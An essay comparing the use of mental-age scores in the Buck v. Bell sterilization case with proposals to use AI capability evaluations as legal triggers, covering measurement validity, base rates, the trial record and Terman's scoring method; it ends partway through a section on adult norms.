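# Test scores as legal triggers: mental age in Buck v. Bell and capability evaluations of AI models

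## What does it mean to make a proxy measure a legal trigger?

Law often deals with qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intelligence or a machine's capacity to cause harm. Officials therefore rely on proxy measures, which are measurable things that stand in for those qualities. A proxy measure becomes a legal trigger if the law requires or permits some consequence once a court or an official has established it. A breathalyser reading is a familiar example. Two others, about a century apart, involve tests of mental ability, the first given to a person and the second to computer programs.

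In 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed state institutions to sterilize inmates classed as feeble-minded, the period's legal and medical category for people doctors judged mentally deficient. The superintendent of one institution petitioned to sterilize Carrie Buck, who was 18, and gave her mental age as nine. A person's mental age is the age at which an average child does as well as that person on an intelligence test. The US Supreme Court upheld the sterilization order in Buck v. Bell in May 1927, and the institution sterilized her that October.

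Lawmakers now propose to restrict AI developers according to what their models can do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, defines the forbidden systems partly as those that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that ordinarily means forced dissolution. To apply such a definition, officials would need evidence of what a model can do. Much of it would probably come from capability evaluations, which are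 structured tests of a model's abilities, and their numerical results, called capability scores.

The two cases resemble each other in their reasoning, which moves from a score to a hidden quality, then to a future harm and a drastic remedy. But Buck v. Bell is not a precedent for AI law, and a company that loses a product suffers nothing like what Buck suffered. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, the standard task sets on which researchers rank AI models. It argues that both instruments describe and judge performance at once, so ethical values enter into seemingly technical choices such as which tasks to include. The paper addresses benchmark design and research ethics, not what happens when a legislature attaches a penalty to the result.

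### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists and educational testers have spent decades naming the ways a score can mislead, and AI researchers have begun to use the same terms. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, an account of a workshop on AI testing, quotes one organizer, Koyejo, on how psychology once struggled with a similar problem, measuring traits that seemed unmeasurable, and learned to infer them from patterns across many tests.

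A construct is the quality that a test's makers want it to measure, such as intelligence or the ability to help someone build a weapon. A cut-off is the score at which the legal or practical consequence changes. The scale itself does not determine where the cut-off falls, and the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes setting cut-offs as a process that often rests on judgment.

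Reliability is the consistency of scores when testers repeat a measurement. For an individual, testers usually express it as the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the chance error in one person's score. NCME defines the standard error by an imaginary experiment in which the same person takes the test repeatedly under identical conditions. Testers can rarely do this, so they usually estimate the error from group data. Even a modest error matters near a cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, the standard error is 4 and the errors follow the normal curve, a person whose true score is 72 will score below 70 on about three attempts in ten.

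The imaginary experiment becomes practical with an AI model, because testers can run the same questions a thousand times. But *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, notes that modern systems are markedly sensitive to small changes in their input, even changes that nobody designed to cause errors. A model's score may therefore be very stable on one wording of a task and quite different on another, which limits the value of repeating the same questions.

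A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), imagines a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, and 0 is none.) That figure and a description of the conditions are enough for forecasting sweaty palms, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class or vocational aim. Together, these correlations support the anxiety interpretation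 and count against academic ambition.

A test can fall short in two standard ways. It may leave out important parts of the construct, or unrelated factors may influence its scores. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems has the second defect, since a child may fail it because of poor reading. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies both categories to tests of language models.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome that matters. A score can have it even if nobody understands the construct being measured. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but that a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Someone must still choose which outcome to predict. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that IQ researchers had to decide whether to predict health, schooling or occupation,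 and that each choice reflects what people value.

A cut-off produces two kinds of error. In a test for danger, a false positive is a safe case flagged as dangerous, which leads to wrongful restriction, and a false negative is a dangerous case passed as safe, which leads to wrongful inaction.

### Four steps from a score to a legal action

A law that acts on a score in order to prevent harm relies on four claims:

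1. The score is accurate.
2. The score shows the quality.
3. The quality predicts the harm.
4. The legal action prevents the harm.

The scheme is related to one that Kane, a theorist of test validity, devised for educational testing. *Validation of educational assessments* explains that an examiner infers a score from a performance, an overall result from several scores, real-life performance from test performance, and finally a decision, and that any of these inferences may be unjustified. *The interpretation-use argument* reports Kane's view that the number and choice of steps should depend on the intended use, and adds that writing them out exposes the gaps. For a legal trigger, it helps to separate the quality from the harm, because a person can have a low mental age, or a model a high capability, without harming anyone.

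The first step fails when chance error, a scoring mistake or a badly run test produces the wrong number. The second fails when the number is right but people misread it, and AI testing has a poor record here. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition at all, and slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence for their construct validity. The review covered benchmarks in general rather than tests for dangerous abilities, so it does not show that any particular safety evaluation is unsound, but it does show that a published score cannot be assumed to measure what the benchmark claims to measure.

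At the third step, the test measures a real quality, but the forecast based on it is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the significance of a dangerous-capability test depends on whether the ability carries over to the environments, tools and permissions that an actual harm would involve. Ethics widens the gap between the test and the actual harm, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon and must substitute a harmless task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) concedes that performance on such substitutes does not always predict real-world outcomes. It proposes that researchers first show that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. Its example of a passing mark is explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data, so a substitute could pass with most of the variation unexplained.

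The fourth step concerns the remedy, and better tests cannot make a remedy effective. Sterilizing a woman does nothing about poverty that has other causes. Dissolving one company prevents little if a competitor releases a model with the same abilities a month later.

Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold only about 66% of the time. A decision not to intervene because of a reassuring score depends on a similar chain. The score must be accurate, it must show that the dangerous quality is absent, and there must be no other way for the harm to occur. A test that misses half of what it is meant to measure can err just as easily in either direction when used to judge whether a model is dangerous.

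### Rare dangers and false alarms

How likely a flagged case is to be dangerous depends on both the accuracy of the test and the base rate, the share of dangerous cases among all those tested.

Suppose that 1% of cases are dangerous and that a test is right 90% of the time, on dangerous and on safe cases alike. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, but the test wrongly flags a tenth of these, or 990. It has flagged 1,080 cases in all, of which 90 are dangerous:

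(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

So only about 8% of the flagged cases are dangerous, although the test is "90% accurate". If the base rate were 10%, half of the cases flagged by the same test would be dangerous. A second test of equal quality, given only to the flagged cases, would raise the share from 8% to about 45%, provided that its errors were independent of the first test's. Two tests built on the same mistaken idea of the construct would not have independent errors.

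The example also has ten false negatives. They are only about one in 900 of the 8,920 cases that pass, but if each could kill thousands of people, they might matter more than all 990 false alarms. There are eleven false positives for every true positive, so restricting every flagged case is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in a dangerous case is more than eleven times the harm done by restricting a safe one. If the restriction works only half the time, the ratio has to exceed 22. Requiring further tests might easily meet that condition when the feared harm is a catastrophe. An action that nobody can undo if the finding proves wrong is much less likely to meet it.

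Where to put the cut-off is therefore partly a moral question. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li invoke the argument from inductive risk, which holds that when errors can do especially serious social harm, ethical and political values should influence how much evidence people demand. Here errors in either direction can do serious harm, so it is difficult to decide how much evidence to demand. The 1% is also an assumption made for the calculation, because nobody has a long record of dangerous and safe cases among advanced AI models from which to take the real figure.

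### Three ways a score enters law

The simplest arrangement is an automatic cut-off. Most US states make it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or more, however well the person was driving. The legislature has settled the later steps of the inference in advance for everyone. A driver can dispute the first step by arguing that the machine was faulty, but proving an unusual tolerance for alcohol does not help.

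Rules that rely on a proxy always get some cases wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on proxy terms in technology law, uses the legal philosopher Schauer's example of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. The limit is overinclusive, since it forbids some safe driving, and underinclusive, since it permits some dangerous driving. It may still be the better rule, because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. Problems arise when the proxy drifts too far from the rule's purpose or when someone exploits the gap between them. A 1967 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that would send missiles into an orbital path and bring them down before they had completed a circuit. This complied with the treaty's wording but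 defeated much of its purpose.

A rebuttable presumption is softer because the affected party can disprove the conclusion that the law draws from a fact. Under a traditional common-law rule, for instance, a court presumes that someone who has been missing without explanation for seven years is dead, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a recent letter from that person. When a test score creates the presumption, the later steps remain open to challenge, but the affected party has to supply the evidence. How much protection this gives depends on whether that party has the money, access and expertise to disprove the conclusion.

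In the third arrangement, the score is evidence for a broader category that an official or a court applies. A judge deciding whether an elderly man can still manage his own money may look at his result on a memory test, and will probably also hear from his doctor and his family. The legal standard is incapacity, and the judge decides how much weight to give the test result. In principle, every step is open to argument. But a judge with no training in measurement may treat the one number in the file as a cut-off, even though no legislature chose it or examined its error rate.

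Broad categories suit a technology that changes quickly. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Union's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence is also broad and names no test or score. In Carrie Buck's case, the broad category was "feeble-minded," and her mental age was used as evidence that she fit it.

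## What part did mental age play in Buck v. Bell?

Virginia law set no score at which the state could sterilize anyone. Doctors said Carrie Buck had a mental age of nine and used this, along with claims about her mother, baby and morals, as evidence that she was feeble-minded and would have feeble-minded children. A superintendent gave the figure in court, and her lawyer did not ask him how he had obtained it. A state appeal court later repeated the figure as fact, and the US Supreme Court upheld the sterilization order without mentioning it.

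### Two statutes and no cut-off

The legal definition of feeble-mindedness came from a 1916 statute, *An ACT to define feeble-mindedness (1916)*, as transcribed by Encyclopedia Virginia. It covered people with a mental defect "from birth or from an early age" who could not manage their own affairs or learn to do so, and who were a danger to themselves and others. A commission of a judge or justice and two physicians decided who met the definition. The statute required an intelligence test only afterwards, as a check on the commission's decision. Staff at the institution had to observe the person for at least two months and give him the Binet-Simon scale, the test from which mental ages came, "or some other approved test of mentality". The statute set no passing score. If the superintendent and an expert he chose then decided that the person was not feeble-minded, the institution had to send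 him back.

A commission could commit someone without a test score. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985), which draws on the private papers and board minutes behind the case, describes the commitment of Willie Mallory, a Richmond mother, in 1916. By her own account, a doctor asked her whether a picture on the wall showed a dog or a lady, then said, "I can't get that woman in". A probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves". Mallory was sent to the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, near Lynchburg, where the superintendent, Albert Priddy, sterilized her and one of her daughters.

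Mallory sued. Priddy told the court that the operation had been medically necessary, and the jury believed him, but the judge reportedly warned him not to sterilize anyone else until the law changed. Priddy spent the next several years trying to change it. He got his chance in 1923, when the governor was pressing the state's overcrowded institutions to save money. Aubrey Strode, a former state senator who had long supported the Colony, drafted the sterilization bill.

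The resulting Sterilization Act of March 1924, which Encyclopedia Virginia prints as *Chapter 46B of the Code of Virginia § 1095h–m (1924)*, covered only the inmates of five state institutions. A superintendent who wanted to sterilize an inmate had to petition his institution's board of directors. The board could order the operation if it made four findings:

1. The inmate was insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic.
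2. The inmate was, "by the laws of heredity", the probable potential parent of "socially inadequate offspring likewise afflicted".
3. The operation would not harm the inmate's general health.
4. It would promote the welfare of both the inmate and society.

None of the four refers to a test or a number. Mental age was directly relevant to the first. The second also required a theory of inheritance, and "socially inadequate" does not describe a level of intelligence.

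### The Colony's board

Carrie Buck was 17 and seven months pregnant when a commission declared her feeble-minded on 23 January 1924. Her foster parents, the Dobbses, had asked for the hearing. She gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March and entered the Colony on 4 June. Carrie's mother, Emma Buck, was already an inmate there.

Priddy put Carrie's case to the board on 10 September, after observing her for three months. The National Archives summarizes his statement in DocsTeach's *Statement of Evidence before Board of Directors from Dr. A.S. Priddy* (1924). He gave her mental age as nine and called her "feebleminded of the lowest grade Moron class". ("Moron" was then a technical term for the mildest of three grades, above "imbecile" and "idiot".) He also called her a moral delinquent and the mother of a mentally defective child. Yet he told the board she was physically capable of earning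 her own living if sterilization protected her from childbearing. That claim is hard to reconcile with a legal category for people who could not manage their own affairs or learn to. The only alternative to sterilization he saw was to keep her in custody for the thirty years or so that she could have children.

Strode, acting for Priddy, asked Carrie whether she had anything to say. Lombardo reports that she answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." The board then made all four findings, using the Act's wording.

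### What the trial court heard about scores

Carrie's court-appointed guardian, Robert Shelton, appealed to the circuit court of Amherst County, which took evidence on 18 November 1924. The transcript in DocsTeach's *Testimony of Dr. A.S. Priddy from Hearing on Appeal* (1924) shows that the score played a small part in the state's case. When Strode asked Priddy why he wanted to sterilize Carrie, Priddy began with the cost of keeping her, about $200 a year for thirty years. When Strode asked what signs of feeble-mindedness she had shown, Priddy began with her mother, whose mental age the Colony's tests had put at about seven years and eleven months. He said Carrie herself had proved feeble-minded "by history and mental examination and observation". He gave her score only when Strode asked for it: "Mentally it is nine years - a middle-grade moron".

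Two months earlier, the same score had put Carrie in the lowest grade. Under cross-examination, Priddy said that imbeciles had mental ages from about four to seven, low-grade morons from eight to ten, middle-grade morons twelve, and high-grade morons up to fourteen or fifteen. By that list Carrie was a low-grade moron after all, and Emma was an imbecile, one month below the low-grade moron band. Lombardo, who relies on a 1915 state report, treats "middle-grade" as the correct label for Carrie and places Emma among the low-grade morons. No finding depended on the grade, since the Act treated every grade alike. Still, Priddy, the state's chief witness, applied his own scale inconsistently. Neither lawyer remarked on this or asked him who had tested Carrie, when, or how she had answered.

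Another witness had contradicted Emma's score. Anne Harris, a district nurse in Charlottesville who had known the family for about twelve years, estimated that Emma had "the mentality of a child of twelve", four years above the tested figure (DocsTeach, *Testimony of Anne Harris from Hearing on Appeal*, 1924). Harris mentioned no test, so hers was probably the weaker evidence. But she had dealt with Emma for so long that the gap deserved a question, and nobody asked Priddy about it when he gave evidence.

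Carrie's mental age of nine also helped the state because it was low enough to support the label but high enough for domestic service. Priddy agreed in cross-examination that sterilizing an "idiot" would do society no good, because idiots were not supposed to have children. The law was meant for women of higher grades, who could leave the Colony and work. Priddy thought that 75 to 100 of his female patients were suitable, and that their departure would make room for others on a long waiting list.

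### Vivian and the third generation

The state had no mental age for Vivian, who was not yet eight months old. Its evidence about her came largely from Caroline Wilhelm, a Red Cross social worker. American Medical News (2009) quotes Wilhelm as saying that the baby seemed "not quite normal", but "just what it is, I can't tell". She was comparing Vivian with another baby in the Dobbs family, who was three days older, and she admitted that her knowledge of the mother might have prejudiced her. A month earlier, she had told Strode there was no evidence of any defect in the child.

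Eugenicists held that society could improve its population by controlling who had children. Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics researcher from the Carnegie Institution, had also investigated Carrie, her mother, her daughter Vivian and her wider family, according to the summary in DocsTeach's *Testimony of A.H. Estabrook from Hearing on Appeal* (1924). After a cursory examination of Vivian, he reported that she "showed backwardness". Vivian later made the honor roll at her school.

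### One source, two experts

Harry Laughlin, the state's most eminent expert, never met any of the Bucks. He was assistant director of the Eugenics Record Office in New York and had published the model sterilization law from which Strode borrowed. He testified by written deposition, and the copy on The New Atlantis website begins with a list of assumed facts "supplied by Superintendent A. S. Priddy".

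Those facts included both women's mental ages on the Stanford revision of the Binet-Simon test, nine years for Carrie at 18 and seven years and eleven months for Emma at 52, and Priddy's opinion that the family belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of antisocial white Southerners. In the same material, Priddy admitted that he could get no satisfactory data on the family and had doubts about who Carrie's father was, but he still considered the "line of baneful heredity" on her mother's side unbroken.

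From this, Laughlin argued in three stages. He first argued that Carrie was feeble-minded, citing her history and her formal commitment to the Colony. He listed the score together with her schooling, her need for supervision, her sexual conduct and her illegitimate child, and concluded, "All this is a typical picture of a low-grade moron." He then argued that the cause was heredity, because her mother was feeble-minded too and because Carrie had lived since the age of four in the better environment of the Dobbs home. Finally, he argued that she was a potential parent of others like herself, since she had already borne a child.

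Laughlin's argument was partly circular, since the board needed to know whether Carrie was feeble-minded and he cited the state's earlier ruling that she was. He also counted it against her that she had "only" reached the sixth grade, though she had attended school for five years and so had advanced at an ordinary pace. He wrote that Wilhelm, in the commitment proceedings, had described Carrie's baby, Vivian, as showing signs of mental defect. This cannot be right unless Wilhelm made a later statement while officials were correcting the commitment papers, because the commission sat nine weeks before Vivian was born.

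After Strode had read the deposition aloud, he asked Priddy whether Laughlin had the facts right. "It is a correct statement of true facts," Priddy answered. The court therefore heard two doctors' worth of agreement from one source. If Priddy had made a mistake about Carrie's score, her morals or her relatives, Laughlin had repeated it, and Priddy had then confirmed his own mistake. (Laughlin was not in fact a physician, which makes his standing as an authority on an individual diagnosis weaker still.)

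### Heredity and morals

The evidence linking Carrie to her future children was even weaker. Asked why she would have defective offspring, Priddy cited "the generally accepted theory of the laws of heredity". In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Dr. J.S. DeJarnette from Hearing on Appeal* (1924), Joseph DeJarnette, superintendent of another state hospital, told the court that "well recognized tests" could safely classify the feeble-minded, but he named none. He tried to explain the laws of heredity by describing Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. He said that human inheritance seemed to work in much the same way, but conceded, "I have no accurate knowledge of it".

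His main illustration was the family the psychologist Henry Goddard called the Kallikaks. A normal man in the eighteenth century reportedly had 480 descendants through a feeble-minded woman, 143 of them feeble-minded, and 496 through his wife, none of them feeble-minded. DeJarnette noted that 143 was a little over a quarter of 480, roughly the proportion he had just predicted. But by his own figures, 293 of the 480 were "undetermined". The true proportion could have been anywhere from 30% to 91%, so the figures could not show a match with Mendel's ratio.

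Most of the local witnesses said little about Carrie herself. In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Virginia Beard from Hearing on Appeal* (1924), a teacher described Carrie's half-brother Roy as behind other boys his age and inclined to "be smart". In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Virginia Landis from Hearing on Appeal* (1924), another witness discussed some supposed relatives and then said, "I don't know Carrie Buck at all." Harris, the nurse, knew almost nothing about Carrie after early childhood, except that a school official had once complained that she wrote notes to boys. By Lombardo's count, seven of the eleven witnesses had never met Carrie or declined to give an opinion on her mind.

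The state used this material to establish a pattern in the family, and it used Carrie's pregnancy both as proof of immorality and as a symptom of mental defect. Each claim supported the others. To anyone who accepted that feeble-minded women were promiscuous, her test score and her pregnancy each strengthened the other as evidence against her.

### The defence that Whitehead did not make

Irving Whitehead, whom Shelton had hired to represent Carrie, called no witnesses, but he objected to much of the state's evidence and moved to strike out Laughlin's deposition. He also asked DeJarnette one serious policy question, whether sterilized women would spread venereal disease after their release. But his hypothetical assumed the state's case against his client, that "this girl" was feeble-minded and had "an immoral tendency", demonstrated by her illegitimate child. When Whitehead asked whether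 DeJarnette had ever traced insanity back through a family, the doctor said no and joked that Adam had been "a little off himself", and Whitehead moved on to syphilis.

Much better evidence was available. In school registers that Lombardo found, a teacher had rated Carrie's deportment and lessons "very good" the year before she left and had recommended her for promotion. Carrie had also attended church and sung in choirs. Her parents had married in 1896, and Lombardo found no record of a divorce, so Virginia law would have presumed her legitimate, contrary to what the court heard. The Dobbses had also contradicted themselves about when her symptoms began. In their petition they gave the age as ten or eleven, but at the commitment hearing they claimed to have noticed peculiarities since her birth, although she had not come to them until she was three or four. The contradiction mattered because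 the 1916 definition required a defect from birth or an early age.

This evidence would have given the judge a reason to ask why Carrie, who had kept up at school, tested at a mental age of nine, and whether the test or the testers might be at fault. It does not prove that she would have scored well on a properly run test.

The most serious omission concerned her pregnancy. Carrie told Lombardo in December 1982 that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her in the summer of 1923, while Mrs Dobbs was away, and a local newspaper had carried an account in 1980. No court tested the accusation, and she was speaking almost sixty years after the event, but several details in the trial record are consistent with it. A social worker testified that Mrs Dobbs had been away because of illness, the date of Vivian's birth implies conception in early summer, and Wilhelm recalled that Mr Dobbs had reported the pregnancy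 and wanted Carrie sent to an institution. If her account is true, the state presented a crime against her as evidence of her defects, and her foster family had a motive to hide her.

Lombardo argues that Whitehead did so little because he meant to lose. Earlier commentators had called him ineffective or supposed that he was working without pay. Whitehead was a boyhood friend of Strode and had sat on the Colony's first board, where he proposed that Priddy sterilize particular patients. The Colony opened a building named after him two months before Carrie arrived. When Priddy remarked at the trial that Whitehead knew two former patients, Whitehead asked the stenographer to record that he knew them "through being a member of the Special Board of Directors", and the judge let the hearing go on.

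The Colony also paid Whitehead more than $1,000 in fees. That proves little by itself, since Carrie had no money and somebody had to pay her lawyer. The board's minutes for 7 December 1925 are much stronger evidence. After Carrie had lost in two courts, Whitehead went with Strode to report to her opponents, and the two men advised that the case was "in admirable shape" for the US Supreme Court and that the board could not hope for a more favourable one. Lombardo infers from this, and from Whitehead's ties to the other side, that the lawsuit was collusive. His account cites no document in which Whitehead admits it, but a lawyer who was trying to win would have had no reason to tell the other side that its prospects were good.

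### How the score became a fact and then disappeared

Priddy died in January 1925, and his successor, John Bell, gave the case its name. The circuit court upheld the order in April. Virginia's highest court also upheld it, in November, in an opinion by West (1925), *Buck v. Bell*. West listed among the facts shown by the evidence that Carrie "had the mind of a child nine years old". He presented this as a description of her mind and mentioned no test, although at trial the number had been a result on a named scale, reported by a witness whom a lawyer could have questioned.

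Holmes did not mention mental age in the opinion he wrote for eight of the nine justices in May 1927. The only age he gave for Carrie was 18. He called her "a feeble-minded white woman", the daughter of a feeble-minded mother and the mother of a feeble-minded child. His most quoted line, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," contradicted the scores in the record. Lombardo points out that the state's own doctors had classed Carrie as a moron, a higher grade than imbecile, and that nobody had assigned Vivian a grade. Holmes may have been using "imbecile" loosely, as people often did, but the Act listed "imbecile" and "feeble-minded" as separate conditions.

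While Holmes was drafting the opinion, Chief Justice Taft told him that the facts about three generations were the strongest argument. That argument relied on the weakest evidence in the case, a social worker's uneasy impression and a brief examination of a baby, to establish the third generation.

Holmes took the facts as the Virginia courts had found them. He wrote that, given the legislature's general declarations about heredity and the specific findings about Carrie, the Court could not say as a matter of law that the grounds for sterilization did not exist, "and if they exist they justify the result". Supreme courts normally accept lower courts' findings of fact, and Whitehead had given the justices no rival evidence. But the record contained warnings, including Wilhelm's confession of possible prejudice, Laughlin's dependence on Priddy and Whitehead's remark about the board.

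Holmes also argued that since the nation sometimes asks its best citizens for their lives, it could ask a "lesser" sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He thought it better to prevent the birth of "degenerate offspring" than to wait to execute them for crimes or let them starve. Whitehead had also objected that the law did not cover feeble-minded people outside the institutions. Holmes replied that the state could begin with those within its reach, and that releasing sterilized inmates would make room for others.

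### The comparison with vaccination

Holmes cited Jacobson v. Massachusetts, a 1905 decision that had upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. He wrote that its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Laughlin had already proposed the analogy in 1922, Strode had adopted it, and West had used it in the state court, where he described vaccination as a surgical operation for the good of the individual and society.

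In both cases, the state interferes with someone's body to prevent future harm to others, and that person may be blameless. But the penalty for refusing under the Massachusetts law was a five-dollar fine, while the Colony could operate on Carrie by force, and the operation was meant to make her permanently infertile.

Compulsory vaccination and sterilization also require different evidence. A state can require everyone to be vaccinated without judging each person's intelligence or family history. The sterilization order depended entirely on such a judgment about one woman, and on a forecast about her future children. Even a court that fully accepted Jacobson would have had to ask whether the judgment about her was sound.

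### Why the procedure did not protect her

Holmes devoted much of his short opinion to the Act's safeguards and concluded that the patient's rights had without doubt been "most carefully considered". The preamble called for sterilization "under careful safeguard and by competent and conscientious authority", in the text given by the DNA Learning Center's *Virginia Sterilization Act of 3/20/1924* (1924). The Act entitled Carrie to thirty days' notice, a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing that she could attend, a written record and two levels of appeal in the state courts, and no surgeon could operate while an appeal was pending. As far as the surviving documents show, officials followed these steps.

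The people who filled these roles had conflicts of interest. Priddy was Carrie's custodian, the petitioner against her, the main witness on her mental condition and the source of the outside expert's facts. West wrote that due process requires an "impartial tribunal", but the first tribunal was the board of Priddy's institution. In August 1924 the board approved 18 of his sterilization petitions at a single hearing, then agreed to delay the operations while Strode prepared a test case. Lombardo shows that at its September meeting the board heard Strode's plans for that case and then judged the petition against Carrie, who would be his opponent in it. The Colony paid Carrie's guardian, who chose a founding member of the board as her lawyer.

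The Act also left gaps that honest officials could not have filled without going beyond it. It gave an inmate the right to a lawyer but not to an independent mental examination or an expert. It did not say how certain the board had to be. It allowed the board to use the commitment papers as evidence, so a finding from a January hearing, for which the law required no intelligence test, could help prove the same point in September. The state's highest court then had to decide the appeal on the trial record. Each court could truthfully say that the one before it had followed the rules, and none re-examined the score, the baby or the family history.

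Whitehead first attacked the science when he asked for a rehearing, after the Supreme Court's decision had provoked protests. He argued that medical and sociological authorities all over the country disputed the benefits of sterilization, and he rejected the comparison between vaccination and "permanent bodily mutilation". These arguments belonged at the trial two and a half years earlier, where witnesses could have supported them. The Court refused the petition on 10 October 1927. Nine days later, Bell operated on Carrie Buck at the Colony, as Undark recounts in *In the Letters of an ‘Imbecile,’ the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017).

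## Could a mental-age score support the conclusion drawn from it?

If Carrie Buck was tested properly, her mental age of nine gave some support to the claim that she was feeble-minded, but almost none to the claim that her children would be too. Alfred Binet and Lewis Terman, the psychologists most responsible for the scale, disagreed sharply about what one could infer from such a score.

### What Binet wanted the scale to do

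Binet and Théodore Simon published their first scale in Paris in 1905, when French schools were about to open special classes and needed a way to choose the pupils. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) restricted the scale to a child's condition at the time of the test. He set aside whether a defect was inborn or acquired, declined to make any prognosis, and left open whether the child could improve. Virginia's statutes depended on the origin of a defect and on a forecast about future children, both of which Binet had excluded.

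He also wrote that the scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because nobody can lay mental qualities end to end like lengths. It ranked people, which he thought was enough for practical purposes. On this view, a person with a mental age of nine does less well than one with a mental age of eighteen, but it makes no sense to call her half as intelligent.

Binet wanted a direct test partly because he distrusted what families told doctors. He warned that parents who hoped to place a child in an institution with free board might even teach the child to feign a defect. The commission in Virginia relied on this kind of witness, and Carrie had not yet been given the Stanford-Binet test when it heard her case. Gould (1984), in *Carrie Buck's Daughter*, read the text of the commitment hearing and found little in it beyond her foster parents' word and her own brief appearance.

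The first scale listed 30 tasks in rough order of difficulty. Binet later assigned tasks to ages, placing each one at the age where two thirds to three quarters of normal children could do it. By 1911 he had 54 tasks, which he had tried on about 200 children.

### How Terman turned answers into a quotient

Terman, a professor at Stanford, found Binet's scale too easy for young children and too hard for older ones. *The measurement of intelligence* (Terman, 1916) describes his revision, which the Colony said it had used on Carrie. He and his students tested about 1,000 children in schools of average social status, all within two months of a birthday. They then moved tasks up and down the scale until the median child of each age scored exactly that age. The finished scale had 90 tasks, and only 19 of Binet's kept their original places.

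An examiner first finds the highest year at which the person passes every task. Each task passed above that year adds two months through year ten, three months at year twelve, and more at higher levels. Someone who passes every task up to year eight, three of the six at year nine and three of the six at year ten gets eight years plus two six-month credits, for a mental age of nine. The year-nine tasks include giving the date, working out change from 25 cents without pencil or coins, repeating four digits backwards and finding rhymes. The year-ten tasks include a vocabulary list and a passage to read and recall.

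Many combinations of passed tasks add up to a mental age of nine, so no one can tell from the total what a person can or cannot do. Some tasks also depend on schooling. Terman let examiners replace the reading task for anyone with less than two years of school, and he conceded that no task was a pure test of native intelligence. He wanted examiners to record schooling, home background and physical handicaps beside the score and to weigh them before reaching a conclusion.

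The intelligence quotient is mental age divided by actual age, usually multiplied by 100. Adults need a special rule, because their scores stop rising while their ages do not. Terman believed that measurable intelligence improved little after 15 or 16, and he treated everyone older as 16. Carrie's quotient is therefore:

9 ÷ 16 × 100 ≈ 56

Dividing Carrie Buck's mental age by her real age of 18 gives a quotient of 50, but Terman's method caps the divisor at 16. Without the cap, older adults would score too low. Her mother, Emma, was 52 and had a mental age of seven years and eleven months. Dividing that by 16 gives 49, but dividing it by 52 gives 15. A quotient of 15 would put her among the "idiots", a class whose minds, on Terman's account, never passed the level of a three-year-old, even though the test put hers at almost eight.

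### Moron or imbecile?

Terman classed quotients below 70 as definite feeble-mindedness. Most morons fell between 50 and 70, and imbeciles between 20 or 25 and 50. He also gave approximate mental ages for adults in each grade. Gould writes that the scores ranked both women as imbeciles and that this explains Holmes's choice of the word. The three sets of boundaries do not agree:

| Source | Imbecile (mental age) | Moron (mental age) | Carrie, at nine |
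|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 3 to 7 | 7 to 11 | moron |
| Priddy's testimony (DocsTeach) | 4 to 7 | 8 to 15 | moron |
| Gould | 6 to 9 | above 9 | imbecile |

Gould does not name the classification he relied on. Priddy was right about Carrie's broad grade, since both her mental age and her quotient fell in the range for morons on the scale the Colony used. Emma's mental age also fell in that range, but her quotient was half a point inside the range for imbeciles. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, the authorities had called her a "low grade moron" in 1920.

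Terman's book partly excuses Priddy's wavering between "lowest grade" and "middle-grade". Terman placed a boy of 15 with a mental age of nine at the "middle-moron level" and called another boy with a quotient of 55 a low-grade moron. Carrie matched the first boy in mental age and the second in quotient. Terman admitted that the lines between the main classes were "absolutely arbitrary" and that the finer grades were not very secure, because nobody had worked out how the minds of feeble-minded people grew.

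### An average adult of thirteen

Terman had much less evidence about adults than about children. He set the upper part of the scale by testing 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students. His chart of "normal adults" covers 62 people, all businessmen or older high-school students.

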